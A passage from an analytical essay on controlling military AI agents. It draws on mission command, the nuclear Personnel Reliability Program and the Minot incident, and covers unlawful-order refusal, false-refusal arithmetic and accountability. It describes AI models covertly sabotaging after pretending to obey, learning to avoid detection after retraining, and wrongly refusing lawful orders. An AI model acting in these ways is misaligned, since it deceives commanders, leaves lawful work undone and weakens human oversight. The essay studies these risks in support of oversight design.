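Nuclear crews work in nearly the opposite way. They follow checklists, and the initiative of Minot's tow crews was part of the problem. An infantry officer is therefore a closer model for an agent than a missile officer is, and the nuclear programme offers little guidance on how an agent should choose its means, which is where agents differ most from weapons.

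Mission command relies on subordinates understanding much that their orders leave unstated. An officer told to capture a bridge knows that destroying it would defeat the purpose and that shooting prisoners is forbidden. Annett and Giordano wrote in September 2025 that AI systems could not yet accurately interpret intent or weigh the moral consequences of their actions. They would give the systems more freedom in sorting intelligence but require immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. Models have since become better at understanding what people want, but an agent can understand an unstated limit and still ignore it.

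Armies reduce misunderstandings by having subordinates explain their plan before they carry it out. An AI agent can do this in seconds, and a commander may spot an unacceptable step. The reasons the agent gives are less dependable. Hill and Blair compare an AI system's explanation to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which accounts for the presents but isn't true.

They would base trust on results instead. General Sherman expected Ulysses Grant's plan to capture Vicksburg in 1863 to fail, but carried out his part because he knew and trusted Grant. A record like Grant's takes a long time to build. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 good plans in a row are only enough to infer a failure rate below 10%, and that assumes someone can tell which plans were good. Pfaff points out that the best available plan may still fail and that a plan based on false reasoning may succeed.

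### Refusing an unlawful order

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. No authorization code can replace an officer who refuses to shoot prisoners, because the order may come from the right person through the proper channel. A leader also needs many people to cooperate in order to use an army, which limits what the leader can do with it, and that limit would disappear if obedient AI agents replaced those people.

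The nuclear forces have left launch crews little room to judge orders for themselves. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Crews check whether an order is genuine, but they have almost no information for judging whether it is wise.

Annett and Giordano want designers to build legal and moral limits into military AI, so that ethical conduct does not depend entirely on the people in the system. On this view, a model that refuses an unlawful order is working as intended. Those who see refusal as a defect answer that a commander needs predictable tools and that a model may misjudge the law. They also object to a private company deciding what the model will refuse, an objection the Pentagon raised to Anthropic's contract limits.

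Both sides are partly right, because most refusals could be wrong even if the model is good at recognising unlawful orders. Suppose that 1 order in 10,000 is unlawful, and that a model refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 1 in 1,000 lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would correctly refuse 90 and wrongly refuse about 1,000. If each refusal sends the order to a military lawyer, stopping 90 crimes is well worth about 1,090 reviews, but there is no time for a review when the order is to shoot down an incoming missile.

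A command system can also tolerate human refusals more easily than refusals by copies of one model. Suppose that five missile crews receive a valid order, any two votes are enough to launch, and each crew has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance of getting fewer than two votes is about 3 in 100,000. If five copies of one model replaced the crews and had a 5% chance of all refusing for the same reason, they would block the launch 5% of the time.

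How a model refuses matters as well. An officer who openly declines an order gives the commander a chance to reconsider or find someone else, while one who pretends to obey and then sabotages the operation misleads the commander about what is happening. Apollo Research counts even covert whistleblowing by an AI model as a failure of reliability, which is reasonable even though the model's motive may seem good. A model can refuse openly and still be corrigible, as long as it does not resist when people retrain or replace it.

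The remaining question is who may overrule the model when it refuses an order. If the person who gave the order can, the refusal gives no protection against that person. If only the developer can, a company has a veto over military operations. The decision would be better left to a lawyer or commander outside the chain that issued the order, in effect another two-person rule. Congress or the Pentagon could also set the grounds for refusal in advance, so that the model's grounds, like an officer's, came from the law.

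### Punishment

Punishment has no real counterpart for AI. An officer who breaks the rules may lose a career or go to prison, which discourages others from doing the same. Retraining a model can change its behaviour, but it does not hold the model accountable for what it did. If the model learns only to avoid detection, it becomes more dangerous.

The people around the agent can still be held accountable. Annett and Giordano would hold designers, commanders and supervisors responsible for their part in what a system does. After Minot, the Air Force relieved several commanders who had not handled the missiles themselves. That kind of accountability gives leaders a reason to check whether their staff are taking shortcuts, and it could give an agency's managers a reason to read the agent's logs.

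The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) never relied on punishment, so the lack of it for AI agents weakens the comparison less than it might seem. Certifying officials remove people because they are no longer sure they are reliable, and they can remove an AI agent for the same reason without first deciding whether it is to blame.
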